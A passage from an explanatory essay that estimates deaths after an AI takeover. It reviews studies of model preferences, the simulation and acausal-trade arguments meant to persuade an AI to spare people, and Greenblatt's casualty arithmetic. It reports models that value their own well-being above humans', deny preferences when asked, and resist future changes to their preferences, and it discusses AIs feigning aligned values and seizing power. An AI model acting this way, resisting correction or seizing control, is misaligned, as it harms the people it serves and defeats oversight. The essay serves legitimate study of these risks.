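*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

with *a* and *b* fitted separately for each group. Comparing the curves gives an exchange rate. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AIs above that of some humans. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

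GPT-4o put some value on human life, unlike an indifferent AI. But the logarithmic curve is troubling, because going from one life to ten adds as much value as going from 830 million to 8.3 billion. Counting from the value of a single life, saving a million people would be worth 60% as much as saving everyone, and saving 830 million would be worth 90% as much. The experiment didn't test numbers anywhere near this large on purpose-built takeover scenarios, so this is only an illustration. If a powerful AI valued lives this way, and had to give something up to save each additional person, it might save a small population and let most people die.

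Later studies cast doubt on how much these answers reveal about behavior. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' preferences in five deployment contexts, using 50 outcomes that included deaths averted and years of life added in seven world regions. It reports that context changes these preferences, so an AI that valued lives in one setting might value them differently in another.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) ranked the preferences of seven newer models on religion, animals, countries and policy. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, but the study found a gap between these preferences and the models' behavior. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) likewise found that preferences inferred from models' decisions under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than their stated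 preferences did.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made each of 20 models carry out whichever task it chose. The models had many preferences that the researchers couldn't easily trace to training objectives, such as a dislike of real estate work. This supports Christiano's view that training leaves a model with a jumble of aims, although it also shows how hard those aims are to predict.

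One of the preferences resembles the distorted care that Soares fears. All 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The effect size implies that, other things equal, a model would pick such a question only about one time in seven. Developers train models to be helpful and pleasant, and the models seem to have learned to avoid upsetting people even when an honest answer would help.

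### Will models pay to spare an animal?

*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring slight care because it tests whether models will give something up to avoid killing. Each model drives a tractor on a simulated farm with 18 animals and can detour around them. The farm also has hay bales, which the tractor can drive over without damage. If a model avoids animals much more often than bales, it is making those detours for the animals' sake.

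When the instructions included one line about harming animals, six models avoided animals at least 61 percentage points more often than bales. When the researchers removed that line, every model drove over at least 84% of the animals and 99% of the bales. One model's message read, "Rabbit ahead, driving through, no harm to tractor." A model called Sol avoided 99% of the bales with the line and drove over 99% of them without it, so it may have treated the line as an instruction to avoid obstacles in general.

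The result weakens the hope that models will spare the weak without being told to, but it is limited evidence about how they would treat people. The models may have understood that no real rabbit was at risk, as a person playing a video game would, and their training emphasizes human life far more than animal life. *HarvestBench* also found that models that killed more animals often had smaller harvests, so at least in this game, ruthlessness brought no clear advantage that training would be likely to reward.

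### Would trained kindness outlast a takeover?

Today's models are usually considerate toward people. This could be because a model values people's welfare, has learned that considerate behavior earns reward, or is playing a considerate character. These can look exactly the same while developers are supervising the model. After a takeover, an AI that valued people's welfare would still have a reason to protect them, but one that only sought reward might take control of the reward itself.

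*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* compares a model's trained manner to a mask. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the mask may control much of what a weaker AI does, and that such an AI might sincerely promise to be good. They would treat a superintelligence as a different person and expect both the mask's control and the promise to fail, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four.

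Research on existing models gives this some support. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that the usual safety training often produces only "shallow alignment", a layer of refusals over capabilities that remain unsafe. Narrow fine-tuning also easily makes friendly models hostile, which suggests that their friendliness isn't very deep. Levin adds that when current AIs defy people, they have usually lapsed into a deluded or malicious persona. He thinks a superintelligence might do the same, in which case any care it had shown before would be a poor guide to how it would then treat people.

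But an AI that really cared about people might also try to keep that care. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their preferences. This is usually a worry, because it could make a misaligned AI resist correction. If the AI's preferences included slight care for people, the same resistance would help keep people alive.

If an AI takes over, that is itself evidence that it doesn't care about people. In a comment on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research, one reader argued that alignment would have to go very well for an AI to care about people in a way that survives superintelligence, and that in that case there would probably be no takeover. For example, if 80% of advanced AIs cared slightly about people and each of these had a 10% chance of taking over, while the rest each had a 40% chance, only half of the AIs that took over would care.

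The shift could be much smaller, because slight care gives an AI hardly any reason not to seize power. Its size depends on what kind of failure leads to takeovers. If developers train an AI toward roughly the right aims and it learns a distorted version of them, some concern for people could easily remain. If the AI ends up with unrelated aims and only pretends to share its developers' values, there is no reason to expect any such concern.

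The reader thought there was about a 1% chance that an AI would spare people because of preferences it got from training. Greenblatt thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that an AI would be kind enough to want to keep humans alive, even if developers put only as much effort into aligning it as was commercially useful.

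## Could the hope of reward from others make an AI spare people?

An AI that placed no value on people's lives might still keep them alive if someone would reward it for doing so. People could offer little after a takeover, since the AI could take whatever they had. But it might expect a reward from aliens it meets later, from civilizations it can never meet, or from whoever is running its world as a simulation. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) argues in detail for relying on such rewards, and drew long replies from Soares and Greenblatt.

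### Selling people to aliens

An AI that spreads through space may eventually meet aliens who have done the same, and some of them might pay to get humanity back. In the comments under Matolcsi's essay, Soares said he mostly expects oblivion after a takeover, but that people are more likely to survive through a sale to nearby aliens than through the stranger bargains described below.

The AI could make this sale without keeping anyone alive, by scanning people's brains and storing the data. Matolcsi thinks the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light-years away, because closer ones would have reached Earth by now. If they and the AI expanded toward each other at almost the speed of light, they would meet in about 50 million years. Data is much easier to keep for that long than a population that needs food and might cause trouble.

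Suppose the AI sees a 1% chance of meeting aliens who would trade the equivalent of a billionth of its resources for humanity. The prospect of that trade is worth ten trillionths of its resources on average. Greenblatt estimates that scanning everyone would take about one trillionth and that a month's delay to shelter them would take 17 trillionths, so the trade would justify scanning people but not sheltering them. Greenblatt counts stored copies as dead if nobody ever runs them, so the death toll could depend on whether the aliens ran the copies 50 million years later.

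The AI would have a better reason to protect people if aliens would reward it only for those who had stayed alive and free. But the aliens would have to be able to check the AI's account of what had happened.

### Trading with people it can never meet

A puzzle that philosophers call Parfit's hitchhiker helps explain acausal trade. You are dying in a desert, and a driver who is very good at reading people offers you a lift if you will pay once you reach a cash machine. In town, you could leave without paying. But the driver only picks up people who will pay, so those who would leave without paying die in the desert. It is better to be someone who pays, even though you pay only after you've been rescued.

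In acausal trade, the parties never meet. According to one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches in which chance events turn out differently. Humans might lose control of AI in some branches and keep it in others. Humans who kept control couldn't send anything to the other branches, but they could work out which kinds of AI took over there and which of those would spare people in return for something they want. They could then build some of what those AIs want in their own branch. An AI that cares about the total number of paperclips in all branches would gain by sparing people if it correctly predicted that these humans would make paperclips in return.

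Let *w* be the share of branches in which people keep control, *T* the share of their resources that they pay to AIs elsewhere, and *K* the share an AI gives up by sparing people. If all branches are equally rich, the AIs gain from the trade when

*w* × *T* > (1 − *w*) × *K*.

In the comments under Matolcsi's essay, Greenblatt gave numbers he considered conservative. If evolved beings, human or alien, control 1% of all resources and use a millionth of their share to save others from AI, the reward would be a hundred-millionth of the total. Greenblatt estimates that keeping Earth livable would take under a billionth of an AI's resources, so the reward would be at least ten times what the AI gives up.

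Both sides can gain because they value planets differently. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible values every planet equally. Most people would barely notice if a civilization with billions of galaxies had ten fewer planets, but would care a great deal whether everyone on Earth survived. Matolcsi accepts that the trade is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of well-being and would rather fill ten planets with happy people than save one. But not everyone has to take part. If the eight billion people now alive divided the reachable universe equally, 80 of them could provide a hundred-millionth of it.

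One of Matolcsi's commenters stressed that these trades multiply the benefits of success but can't replace it. People in successful branches give up resources for every planet that people in failed branches keep, so if humans almost never succeed, they have almost nothing to offer.

### From Nelson's threat to anthropic capture

Acausal trade works only with an AI that cares about what happens in places its actions can't physically affect. An AI in a simulation would have an ordinary reason to spare people, because whoever runs the simulation could reward it directly.

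In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if advanced civilizations run many simulations of their ancestors, most minds like ours are in simulations. In a 2007 mailing list post, Rolf Nelson applied this to rogue AI. He imagined an AI that wants only to calculate some number to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the Earth into a computer to do it. He promised that if humanity ever built a friendly AI, he would ask it to recreate the rogue one in a simulation. He would let the copy finish its calculation if it spared humanity, but switch it off before it finished if it tried to destroy humanity. The real rogue AI, having read this promise on the internet, couldn't be sure it wasn't the copy.

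Nelson gives an example on the blog page *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). Suppose that killing everyone is worth 1 to the AI if its world is real and 0 if its world is a simulation, while sparing people is worth 0.999 either way. If the AI thinks the chance of a simulation is *p*, killing everyone is worth 1 − *p* on average, so it should spare people whenever *p* is above one in 1,000.

The heading refers to the philosopher Adam Elga, who discussed a similar case in 2004, with humans instead of AIs. In it, Dr. Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, since he might be the duplicate, but wasn't entirely comfortable with this conclusion.

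Bostrom mentioned the idea briefly in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it "anthropic capture". An AI's reasoning about whether it is probably in a simulation would restrain it, even if no simulator existed. *Message to Any Future AI* developed what it calls "Rolf Nelson's attack" and addressed the argument to future AIs. It adds that a simulation may contain further simulations, so an AI that escaped one could still be in another.

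### Matolcsi's scheme, step by step

Matolcsi relies mainly on reward, where Nelson relied on the threat of switching the AI off. The scheme would work like this:

1. Humans in some world succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their aims, and settle a large part of the universe.
2. They use a small part of it to simulate many civilizations that are about to build advanced AI. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, they use real planets under an artificial sky.
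3. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, they watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent other dangerous AIs, leave people unharmed, and alter itself so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
4. It must do this before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether its world is real.
5. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it fails, they stop it and at best let it go on running on a server.

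An AI that takes over our world won't know whether it is in one of these tests. Once it has altered itself so that it must leave Earth alone, it can go on to conquer the universe. As it expands, it will become more confident that its world is real, but it will still be bound by that change.

If the AI thinks the chance of such a simulation is *p*, its choices are:

| | If simulated (*p*) | If real (1 − *p*) |
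|---|---|---|
| Spare people | Ten planets | Everything except one planet |
| Take the Earth | No planets | Everything |

Sparing people gains it ten planets with probability *p* and loses it one with probability 1 − *p*. If it values all planets equally, it should spare people when

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which means when *p* is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If it also thought there was only an even chance that the simulators would keep their word, the threshold would rise to 1 in 6.

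But an AI may lose much more than one planet by sparing people. If doing so delayed it by even a month, it would lose about 30 billion stars. Even if it valued a star no more than a planet, it would have to put the chance that its world was real below about one in three billion for a reward of ten planets to be enough. Matolcsi therefore proposes that the simulators find out how much the AI expects to lose and reward it with considerably more. He estimates that a year's delay would lose it no more than a hundred-millionth of the universe, allowing for rival aliens who would claim territory in the meantime. A reward of one ten-millionth of the universe would again be ten times the loss, so the threshold would again be a 1 in 11 chance that the AI's world was simulated.

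The bargain is easier to strike with an AI whose goals are limited. If it wants only to survive, or to finish one difficult task, an extra planet is worth little to it, but being switched off in a simulation would defeat its goal. Matolcsi suggested that such an AI might even hand over power to a successor that shares human aims, in return for guaranteed survival. He later thought this less likely, because commenters pointed out that other simulators could make competing offers to the same AI.

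### Does the number of simulations matter?

Matolcsi suggests running enough simulations that an AI would consider itself more likely to be in one than not. But for an ideal reasoner, only the total payment matters. Suppose that people succeed in a share *w* of worlds, and that each successful civilization runs *n* simulations and pays *R* in each. If the AI counts every simulated copy and every real AI equally, the odds that it is in a simulation are *wn* to 1 − *w*. It gains by sparing people when

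*w* × *n* × *R* > (1 − *w*) × *K*.

Since *n* × *R* is the total reward, this is the same condition as for acausal trade. A million simulations that each give the AI ten planets are worth as much to it as one that gives it ten million planets.

Soares used the same point to argue that the scheme doesn't need the simulations, and Matolcsi agreed that this is true for an AI that reasons ideally and cares about the universe as a whole. He would still run them, because the first AI to take over might not reason like that. It could dismiss trade with other branches but still worry that it was being tested. Spreading the same reward over a million simulations would take few extra resources and might persuade such an AI.

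### Soares's objections

Before Matolcsi's essay, Soares argued that sophisticated reasoning about decisions wouldn't make an AI generous. Such an AI cooperates only when cooperation gets it more of what it wants.

Soares also thought an AI could tell when it was in the real world. It could set itself problems that take enormous computing power to solve but little to check, or watch how a real stock market responded to its trades. Matolcsi replied that such tests would expose simulations built with today's technology, but that a civilization with the resources of whole galaxies could fool a young AI. His scheme also requires the AI to commit itself before running such tests. A new AI might find it hard to make a binding change to its own aims, so he would let it take as long as it needed.

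Soares also pointed out that people can't persuade an AI to give them half the universe by promising to return a small part of that half. An AI that gave away half and got back 1% of the universe would have 51%, when it could have kept everything. The reward Matolcsi proposes avoids this problem because it comes from worlds where people kept control, and he asks for much less than he offers.

Matolcsi and Soares also disagreed about threats. An AI that gives in to threats encourages others to threaten it, so a sensible one might ignore them all, which counts heavily against Nelson's plan. Matolcsi said he was offering a reward, and would make sure that even an AI that failed the test was better off for having existed. Soares thought this could still be a threat against an AI that cared only about its own experiences, because the simulators would be creating copies with worse experiences to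 change its behavior.

He also asked why successful humans would hand over planets, since they might find better uses for them once they were safe. One commenter compared Matolcsi's commitment to a child's vow to spend all their adult money on comic books, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honor a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of it. The commenter didn't think the comparison held, because rich adults soon run out of good ways to spend money, while people who want to create as much well-being as possible could use every planet.

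### What if success is 75 coincidences away?

Soares's most serious objection was that the branches where humanity keeps control of AI might be too rare to offer enough reward for sparing people in the others. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance of keeping control without believing that it does so in 20% of branches. A patient awaiting biopsy results may see a 20% chance of cancer, but the tumor is already either malignant or benign, and the result will be the same in nearly every branch. Humanity's success or failure may likewise be almost settled already, even though nobody knows which it will be.

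Suppose that humanity is on course to fail and could be saved only by 75 quantum coincidences, each with an even chance of happening. All of them happen in 2<sup>−75</sup> of branches, or about one in 4×10<sup>22</sup>. A civilization could reach roughly 2×10<sup>21</sup> stars. If the survivors gave away all of their stars, that would come to about a twentieth of a star for each failed branch.

Soares later explained that 75 was roughly the point at which the survivors could no longer offer a star, not an estimate. They would run out much sooner if sparing people caused a delay, or if they were willing to offer only the ten-millionth that Matolcsi suggests. The table shows how common success would have to be for the reward to cover the AI's loss.

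| What the AI loses | If survivors pay everything | If survivors pay a ten-millionth |
|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 branch in 2×10<sup>21</sup> (71 coincidences) | 1 in 2×10<sup>14</sup> (48) |
| A month's delay | 1 in 60 billion (36) | 1 in 6,000 (13) |
| A year's delay | 1 in 5 billion (32) | 1 in 500 (9) |

Matolcsi accepted that if only one branch in a billion succeeded, it would be hard to compensate an AI for a year's delay. But he thought the world was too chaotic for success to be anywhere near as rare as 2<sup>−75</sup>. For example, a war over Taiwan could halt chip production, or a key researcher could fall ill. He added that if such chance events made almost no difference, a career in AI safety wouldn't either, and Soares would do more good by buying malaria nets.

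Greenblatt made a similar argument about Soares's birth, which depended on chance events a few decades ago. If Soares's existence lowers the risk of takeover by even one in ten billion, chance has changed the outcome in far more than 2<sup>−75</sup> of the branches since then.

Soares answered that an outcome can be physically settled and still depend on what people choose to do. He agreed that 75 coincidences could change a lot if they began 50 years ago, because different people would have been born, but he said he meant the figure for people in the last moments before an AI kills them, who have almost no surviving counterparts. Survivors whose history split from ours earlier would be more common, but they would have many more doomed populations to rescue and less reason to care about ours.

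He also doubted that survivors could identify the right AIs to pay. One AI might aim to make paperclips and another gold obelisks, and the survivors might waste most of their payment on AIs that never existed. Matolcsi replied that the survivors only have to guess right on average. Suppose there are 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely kinds of AI. Each kind takes over in one failed branch out of 2<sup>100</sup>, and if the survivors choose at random which kind to pay, each gets paid in one successful branch out of 2<sup>100</sup>. Both sides of the bargain shrink by the same factor, so the bargain is still worthwhile.

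Matolcsi offered Soares a $100 bet on this point, with outside judges. While they settled the terms in private, Soares conceded that his argument about identifying the right AIs was wrong. He still thought the scheme amounted to a sale to aliens, who might or might not treat people well.

### Insurance between civilizations

Greenblatt suggested that civilizations could in effect insure one another before knowing which of them would keep control of their AI. For example, three inhabited planets might each have an independent 50% chance of losing control, and each might resolve to spend up to a thousandth of its resources on saving the others if it keeps control. People would then die only if all three planets lost control, so the risk on each planet would fall from 50% to 12.5%.

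The benefit disappears if the planets fail together. For example, if one fact about computer science makes AI controllable on every planet or on none, the risk stays at 50%. Soares expects failures to be highly correlated. He also thinks competent civilizations would refuse to join, much as nobody would share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumor.

Greenblatt replied that it would be enough for a few civilizations to keep control of their AI. He guessed that even under quite unfavorable facts about AI, more than 0.1% of civilizations that looked about as competent as ours would do so. If those civilizations gave a thousandth of their resources as a reward, the total would be a millionth of all the civilizations' resources, about a thousand times the share he estimates it would take to keep the Earth livable. Soares thinks kindness toward strangers is a likelier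 motive for a rescue than any contract. Either motive would give the AI the same reason to spare people, as long as it expected the reward.

### Rival bidders

An AI willing to spare people for a reward would also consider offers from anyone else. Soares imagined an AI in another failed branch offering to turn two of its planets into paperclips if the local AI would turn one into staples. If such offers were common, the local AI would give up two planets' worth of paperclips by leaving the Earth to people, and the threshold in Matolcsi's scheme would rise from 1 in 11 to 1 in 6.

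Other bidders might want the people themselves, whether as frozen bodies, as copies to run in experiments, or as a few hundred humans in a zoo. Greenblatt pointed out that copies can go to any number of buyers, so somebody who wants them for a strange purpose needn't outbid somebody who wants to give them a good life. Buyers who want living people do compete, because the AI can't both freeze a person and leave them free. And a buyer who wanted only a zoo would save humanity from extinction but barely reduce the death toll.

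Matolcsi expects humans to offer more for Earth than anyone else would, since few others would care about it specifically. That seems reasonable for other AIs that value all planets equally, but nobody knows what aliens would want. One commenter suggested that an AI could also run simulations of its own, to reassure younger versions of itself that they can safely ignore people. Matolcsi replied that the rewards, unlike the simulations, would take substantial resources, and that an AI with no special interest in Earth would have no reason to offer more for it than humans would.

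Even friendly simulators could leave most people dead if they offered the wrong rewards. Matolcsi would give the AI ten planets for leaving people alive and free, and two if it killed everyone but ran their uploads. An AI that thought it equally likely to be in a simulation or in reality would keep people's bodies alive only if doing so lost it less than eight planets more than uploading them. If sheltering people delayed the AI by a month, it would lose billions of stars. The simulators would therefore need to raise the extra reward for keeping bodies alive along with the basic reward.

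It would also be hard to prevent strategic killing with such rewards. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people killed during the takeover, though never below two planets if some free population survived. Suppose the full reward is a ten-millionth of the universe, and the AI is 90% sure it is in a simulation. It would still gain by killing a tenth of humanity if this raised the chance that a real takeover would succeed by more than about one in 11 million. Matolcsi accepts that his argument wouldn't stop an AI from using nuclear weapons against a country that stood in its way, though it might save countries that didn't.

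### Would the AI consider this in time?

In 2007, on the page headed *Adam Elga on deterrence*, Nelson listed ways the strategy could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it thinks about simulations. Its programmers might have built in the assumption that its world is real, or it might have learned to act as if it were, because that usually works. Nelson thought the strategy would need a good deal of luck but might still be worth trying because so much was at stake.

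People's responses to similar arguments are discouraging. Nelson joked that nobody had ever changed how they lived after reading Bostrom's simulation argument. A commenter on Matolcsi's essay asked why humans don't treat crows better, since the descendants of intelligent crows might be simulating us and might reward kindness to birds. Matolcsi answered that no crow ever feared losing the world to primates and promised to reward those that spared crows, whereas people today can promise to reward an AI that spares humans. He wrote the essay partly so that a future AI would find it. But he thinks it quite plausible that an AI would dismiss simulations and acausal trade as unreal and kill everyone anyway.

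An AI that did take these ideas seriously might be hard to predict for another reason. Several commenters argued that if strangers could win concessions from it by describing unseen rewards, others would exploit it too, possibly before it took over.

Greenblatt saw a timing problem with acausal trade. An AI loses most by sparing people during the takeover and just afterwards, when it needs to win quickly and build up its industry, but it may not yet be able to predict what distant civilizations would offer in return. If those civilizations know that their offer won't affect its early choices, they have no reason to make one. Greenblatt thought a clear commitment made by humans beforehand might help by leaving the AI less to work out, but that other branches or aliens would have to make similar commitments.

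An AI unsure whether others would reward it for sparing people could keep them alive until it knew more, and kill them later if a reward seemed unlikely. But if it expected almost as large a reward for scans of people, it could scan everyone and kill them immediately without giving up much of the reward.

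## How do the routes combine into one forecast?

Greenblatt put numbers on all these possibilities in notes that Redwood Research published in September 2025. He estimated that a takeover would kill about 50% of people on average and have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. Every input is a guess, and Greenblatt described the notes as fairly low-effort and the subject as very speculative. One reader commented that it was hard to know how seriously to take any of the percentages. But because Greenblatt wrote his guesses down, anyone can check whether the total follows from them and which ones would change it most.

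The estimate assumes that our world is either real or a simulation that keeps running faithfully, so it leaves out the chance that somebody would switch the simulation off. Greenblatt pictures most of the deaths happening within a few years of the takeover, though full extinction could take much longer.

### How often would restraint work?

The calculation starts with industrial expansion, which Greenblatt expects to kill everyone if an AI has effectively all power and no motive to prevent it. In the notes for Redwood Research, he puts the chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85%. That figure covers both care and the hope of reward. Greenblatt thinks such a motive would fail to protect people about 20% of the time, for reasons such as impatience or a race between AIs. Slight motivation therefore protects people in

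0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

of takeovers, which he rounds to 70%.

One commenter suggested that an imitation of humans might satisfy an AI's interest in them, much as a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet. Such an AI would have no motive to keep people alive, so it belongs with the 15% of AIs that lack one, and the 20% doesn't cover it. If imitations would often be good enough, the 85% is too high.

Greenblatt also sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, strong enough for the AI to give up more than a thousandth of its resources. A delay of about five million years would lose it a thousandth, at the rate Ord calculated for receding galaxies. An AI that cared this much would probably protect people even if it was impatient or had rivals, and a moderate motive might sometimes be enough too. Greenblatt therefore lowers the failure rate from 20% to 15%, which raises the share of takeovers in which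 restraint works to 72%.

This adjustment looks reasonable, and even a little cautious. The overall failure rate would be 13% if the AIs with strong motives were part of the 85% and never failed to protect people, and the rest still failed 20% of the time.

Restraint is missing or fails in the remaining 28% of takeovers. Some of those AIs might not want to expand quickly, so Greenblatt estimates that industrial expansion would kill a high fraction of people in about 25% of takeovers and everyone in 15%. The table shows how he gets from these estimates to expected deaths. He doesn't state the averages for the last two outcomes, but they follow from the contributions he gives.

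| Result of industrial expansion | Share of takeovers | Average share of people killed | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| A high fraction die, but not everyone | 10% | about 70% | 7% |
| Fewer people die, or none | 75% | about 9% | 7% |
| All takeovers | 100% | | 29%, which he rounds to 30% |

Greenblatt doesn't explain why everyone dies in 15 of the 25 cases. These may be the cases where the AI has no motive to spare people, since the chance of that is also 15% and he thinks such an AI would end up killing everyone. The other ten cases would then mostly involve AIs that had some motive to spare people but acted on it too late or too little. But the matching figures may be a coincidence, because an impatient AI could also kill everyone despite caring slightly about them.

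### From separate causes to a total

Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover has an 8% chance of killing many people through hostility, including a 4% chance of killing everyone. He doesn't say how many die in the other 4% of takeovers. If half of humanity dies in those on average, the expected death toll from hostility is about 6% of humanity.

Greenblatt's estimate for the takeover itself leaves out cases where industry causes extinction. In the remaining cases, he expects the AI to kill about 25% of people on average to gain an advantage, with a 5% chance of extinction. Extinction accounts for 5 of those 25 percentage points. The other 20 come from takeovers that leave survivors, in which about 21% of people would die on average.

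| Cause | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | about 30% |
| Hostility | 4% | about 6%, if half die when not everyone does |
| The takeover itself | 5% | about 25% |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%. Adding them slightly overstates the total, because a single takeover could involve more than one cause that would be enough to kill everyone. If the causes are independent, humanity avoids extinction with probability

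0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.775,

so the chance of extinction is 22.5%. Greenblatt's 25% is a little higher than either result, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the guesses.

Adding up expected deaths would cause a much larger error. The three causes sum to about 61%, but that counts some people twice, because a person killed during the takeover can't die again when the oceans boil. To avoid double counting, we can multiply the shares that survive each cause. Using the unrounded 29% for industry, the share who survive all three is

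0.71 × 0.94 × 0.75 = 0.50,

so half of humanity dies.

Greenblatt presents the last step differently. He takes the 25% chance of extinction and says that about 35% of people die in the other 75% of takeovers. The formula for expected fatalities then gives

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.5125,

which he rounds to 50%. He doesn't show where the 35% comes from, but multiplying the survival rates gives almost the same number. If half of all people die on average and 22.5% of takeovers cause extinction, then about 35% of people must die in the takeovers that humanity survives.

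The 50% total follows from the guessed inputs, and rounding changes it by only one or two percentage points. Anyone who thinks it is badly wrong has to dispute those guesses or the assumption that the causes are independent.

### A simplified model

A shorter formula makes it easier to see what each guess does. It is an illustration and not Greenblatt's own method:

deaths = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)(1 − *b*(1 − *r*)).

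Here *a* is the average share of people an AI kills for advantage, and *h* is the share it kills out of hostility. *b* is the share of the remaining people that its industry would kill if unrestrained, and *r* is the chance that restraint works. Each bracket gives the share who survive one danger.

Suppose that *a* is 0.25, *h* is 0.08, *b* is 1 and *r* is 0.7. About 6.2 billion of 8.3 billion people survive the killing for advantage, and 5.7 billion also survive hostility. Restraint fails 30% of the time, and industry then kills everyone who is left, so an average of 4.0 billion people survive. The expected death toll is 52%, which is slightly above Greenblatt's figure, partly because he gives an 8% chance that hostility causes many deaths, whereas the model has an 8% chance that hostility kills everyone.

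The next table keeps *h* at 0.08 and *b* at 1. The middle column uses Greenblatt's guess for killing for advantage, and the columns on either side show the result if that guess is far too high or far too low.

| Chance that restraint works (*r*) | Deaths if *a* = 0.05 | Deaths if *a* = 0.25 | Deaths if *a* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| 0.35 | 69% | 76% | 87% |
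| 0.7 | 39% | 52% | 74% |
| 1 | 13% | 31% | 63% |

In the middle column, each ten-point rise in the chance of restraint saves about 7% of humanity. But even if restraint always works, 31% of people still die. Slight restraint can prevent by-product deaths but hardly affects deliberate killing.

Removing one danger at a time shows how much each matters. Forecast deaths fall from 52% to 31% if industry never kills anyone, to 36% if the AI never kills for advantage, and to just under 48% if it is never hostile. By these guesses, killing for advantage matters nearly as much as industry, though the argument over slight care has mostly been about industry.

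The benefit of preventing strategic killing also depends on whether restraint works afterwards. If restraint never works, an AI that seizes power without bloodshed only postpones the deaths, because its industry later kills everyone it spared. Reducing *a* from 0.25 to 0.15 saves about 6% of humanity, or more than 500 million people, if restraint works 70% of the time, but less than 1% if it works only 10% of the time.

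Setting *b* to 1 assumes that unrestrained industry always kills everyone who is left. If some AIs have no wish to expand, or a few people survive in places the AI never needs, *b* is lower. Lowering *b* to 0.8 cuts the expected toll from 100% to 86% if there is no restraint, but only from 52% to 48% if restraint works 70% of the time. The value of *b* therefore matters most to people who doubt that an AI would hold back.

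The formula can't give the chance of extinction, because an *a* of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of humanity dies in every takeover or that everyone dies in a quarter of takeovers.

### Strong care and weak AIs

The model treats the dangers as independent, so the number of people an AI kills for advantage doesn't change the probability that it is hostile or that it would restrain its industry. In a real takeover, these would probably be related.

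Strong care for humans would reduce every danger because, unlike slight care, it could also prevent much of the strategic and hostile killing. Greenblatt notes that outside rewards could give the AI an equally strong motive to spare them.

Suppose that 30% of takeovers involve strong care, and that in those the AI kills 5% of people for advantage, hostility never occurs, and restraint always works. To keep the overall averages the same, in the other 70% the AI must kill about 34% of people for advantage and 11% of the rest out of hostility, and restraint must work only 57% of the time. The expected death toll is then 5% with strong care and 66% without it. The average across all takeovers is 48%, compared with 52% when the dangers were treated as independent.

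The average falls because the dangers now tend to occur in the same takeovers, where they often threaten people who would have died anyway. The spread changes more than the average does. A forecaster who learned which kind of AI had taken over would now expect either very few people or about two-thirds of humanity to die, rather than about half.

Kindness toward a wider range of creatures wouldn't necessarily save more people. In the comments on the Redwood Research notes, one reader imagined an AI that cared no more about humans than about whales or chimpanzees. This AI would need far more resources for a plan that protected most people, because it would also want to protect the animals and would have to disentangle their ecosystems. Greenblatt thought it more natural for an AI to give extra weight to human preferences, but accepted the point.

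The dangers are also linked because both depend on how powerful the AI is. A weaker AI has more reason to kill people to secure its victory, which raises *a*. It may also be less able to predict what aliens or humans in other branches would offer it in exchange for sparing people, which lowers *r*. Greenblatt thinks it quite plausible that AIs would be capable of acausal trade before their industry killed everyone. He thinks the AIs in *AI 2027* could probably have done it before they killed people. He finds it harder to say whether AIs would be capable in time if killing people is part of the best plan for taking over.

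For example, suppose that half of all takeovers involve weak AIs, which kill 45% of people for advantage and show effective restraint half the time. The other half involve powerful AIs, which kill 5% for advantage and show effective restraint 90% of the time. With hostility unchanged, the expected toll is 75% for the weak AIs and 21% for the powerful ones, or 48% overall. If weak AIs carried out 80% of takeovers, the overall toll would be 64%. Two forecasters who agree about what AIs would want could therefore disagree about the toll because one expects takeovers to come earlier, from less capable systems.

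Levin also connects the routes through the systems that keep people alive. Hospitals and drug factories hold down deaths in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed. Deaths can then suddenly rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from an enemy that wants to exterminate them, but if the army is defeated, a massacre may follow. Levin expects something similar in a conflict with a hostile superintelligence, because people who had lost their power grids, supply chains and armed forces would be much easier to kill by any other method.

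If Levin is right, Greenblatt's expected death toll of 25% in the takeover itself is more likely to be an average of very low and very high tolls than a typical result. Much of the chance of extinction would then come from takeovers in which several protections failed together. This argument is more convincing for the fight over power than for the period after it, when an AI with effectively all power could keep the survivors alive even if they could no longer defend themselves.

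### Would care and trade fail together?

The 85% chance of at least a slight motive combines two reasons for sparing people. In an earlier comment, Greenblatt guessed that trade accounted for about 60% of that figure and the AI's own care for 40%. He also put the chance of enough care at roughly 50%, and thought trade was somewhat more likely than that to provide a motive. If the two were independent, a 70% chance for trade would give exactly the published figure, because

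1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85.

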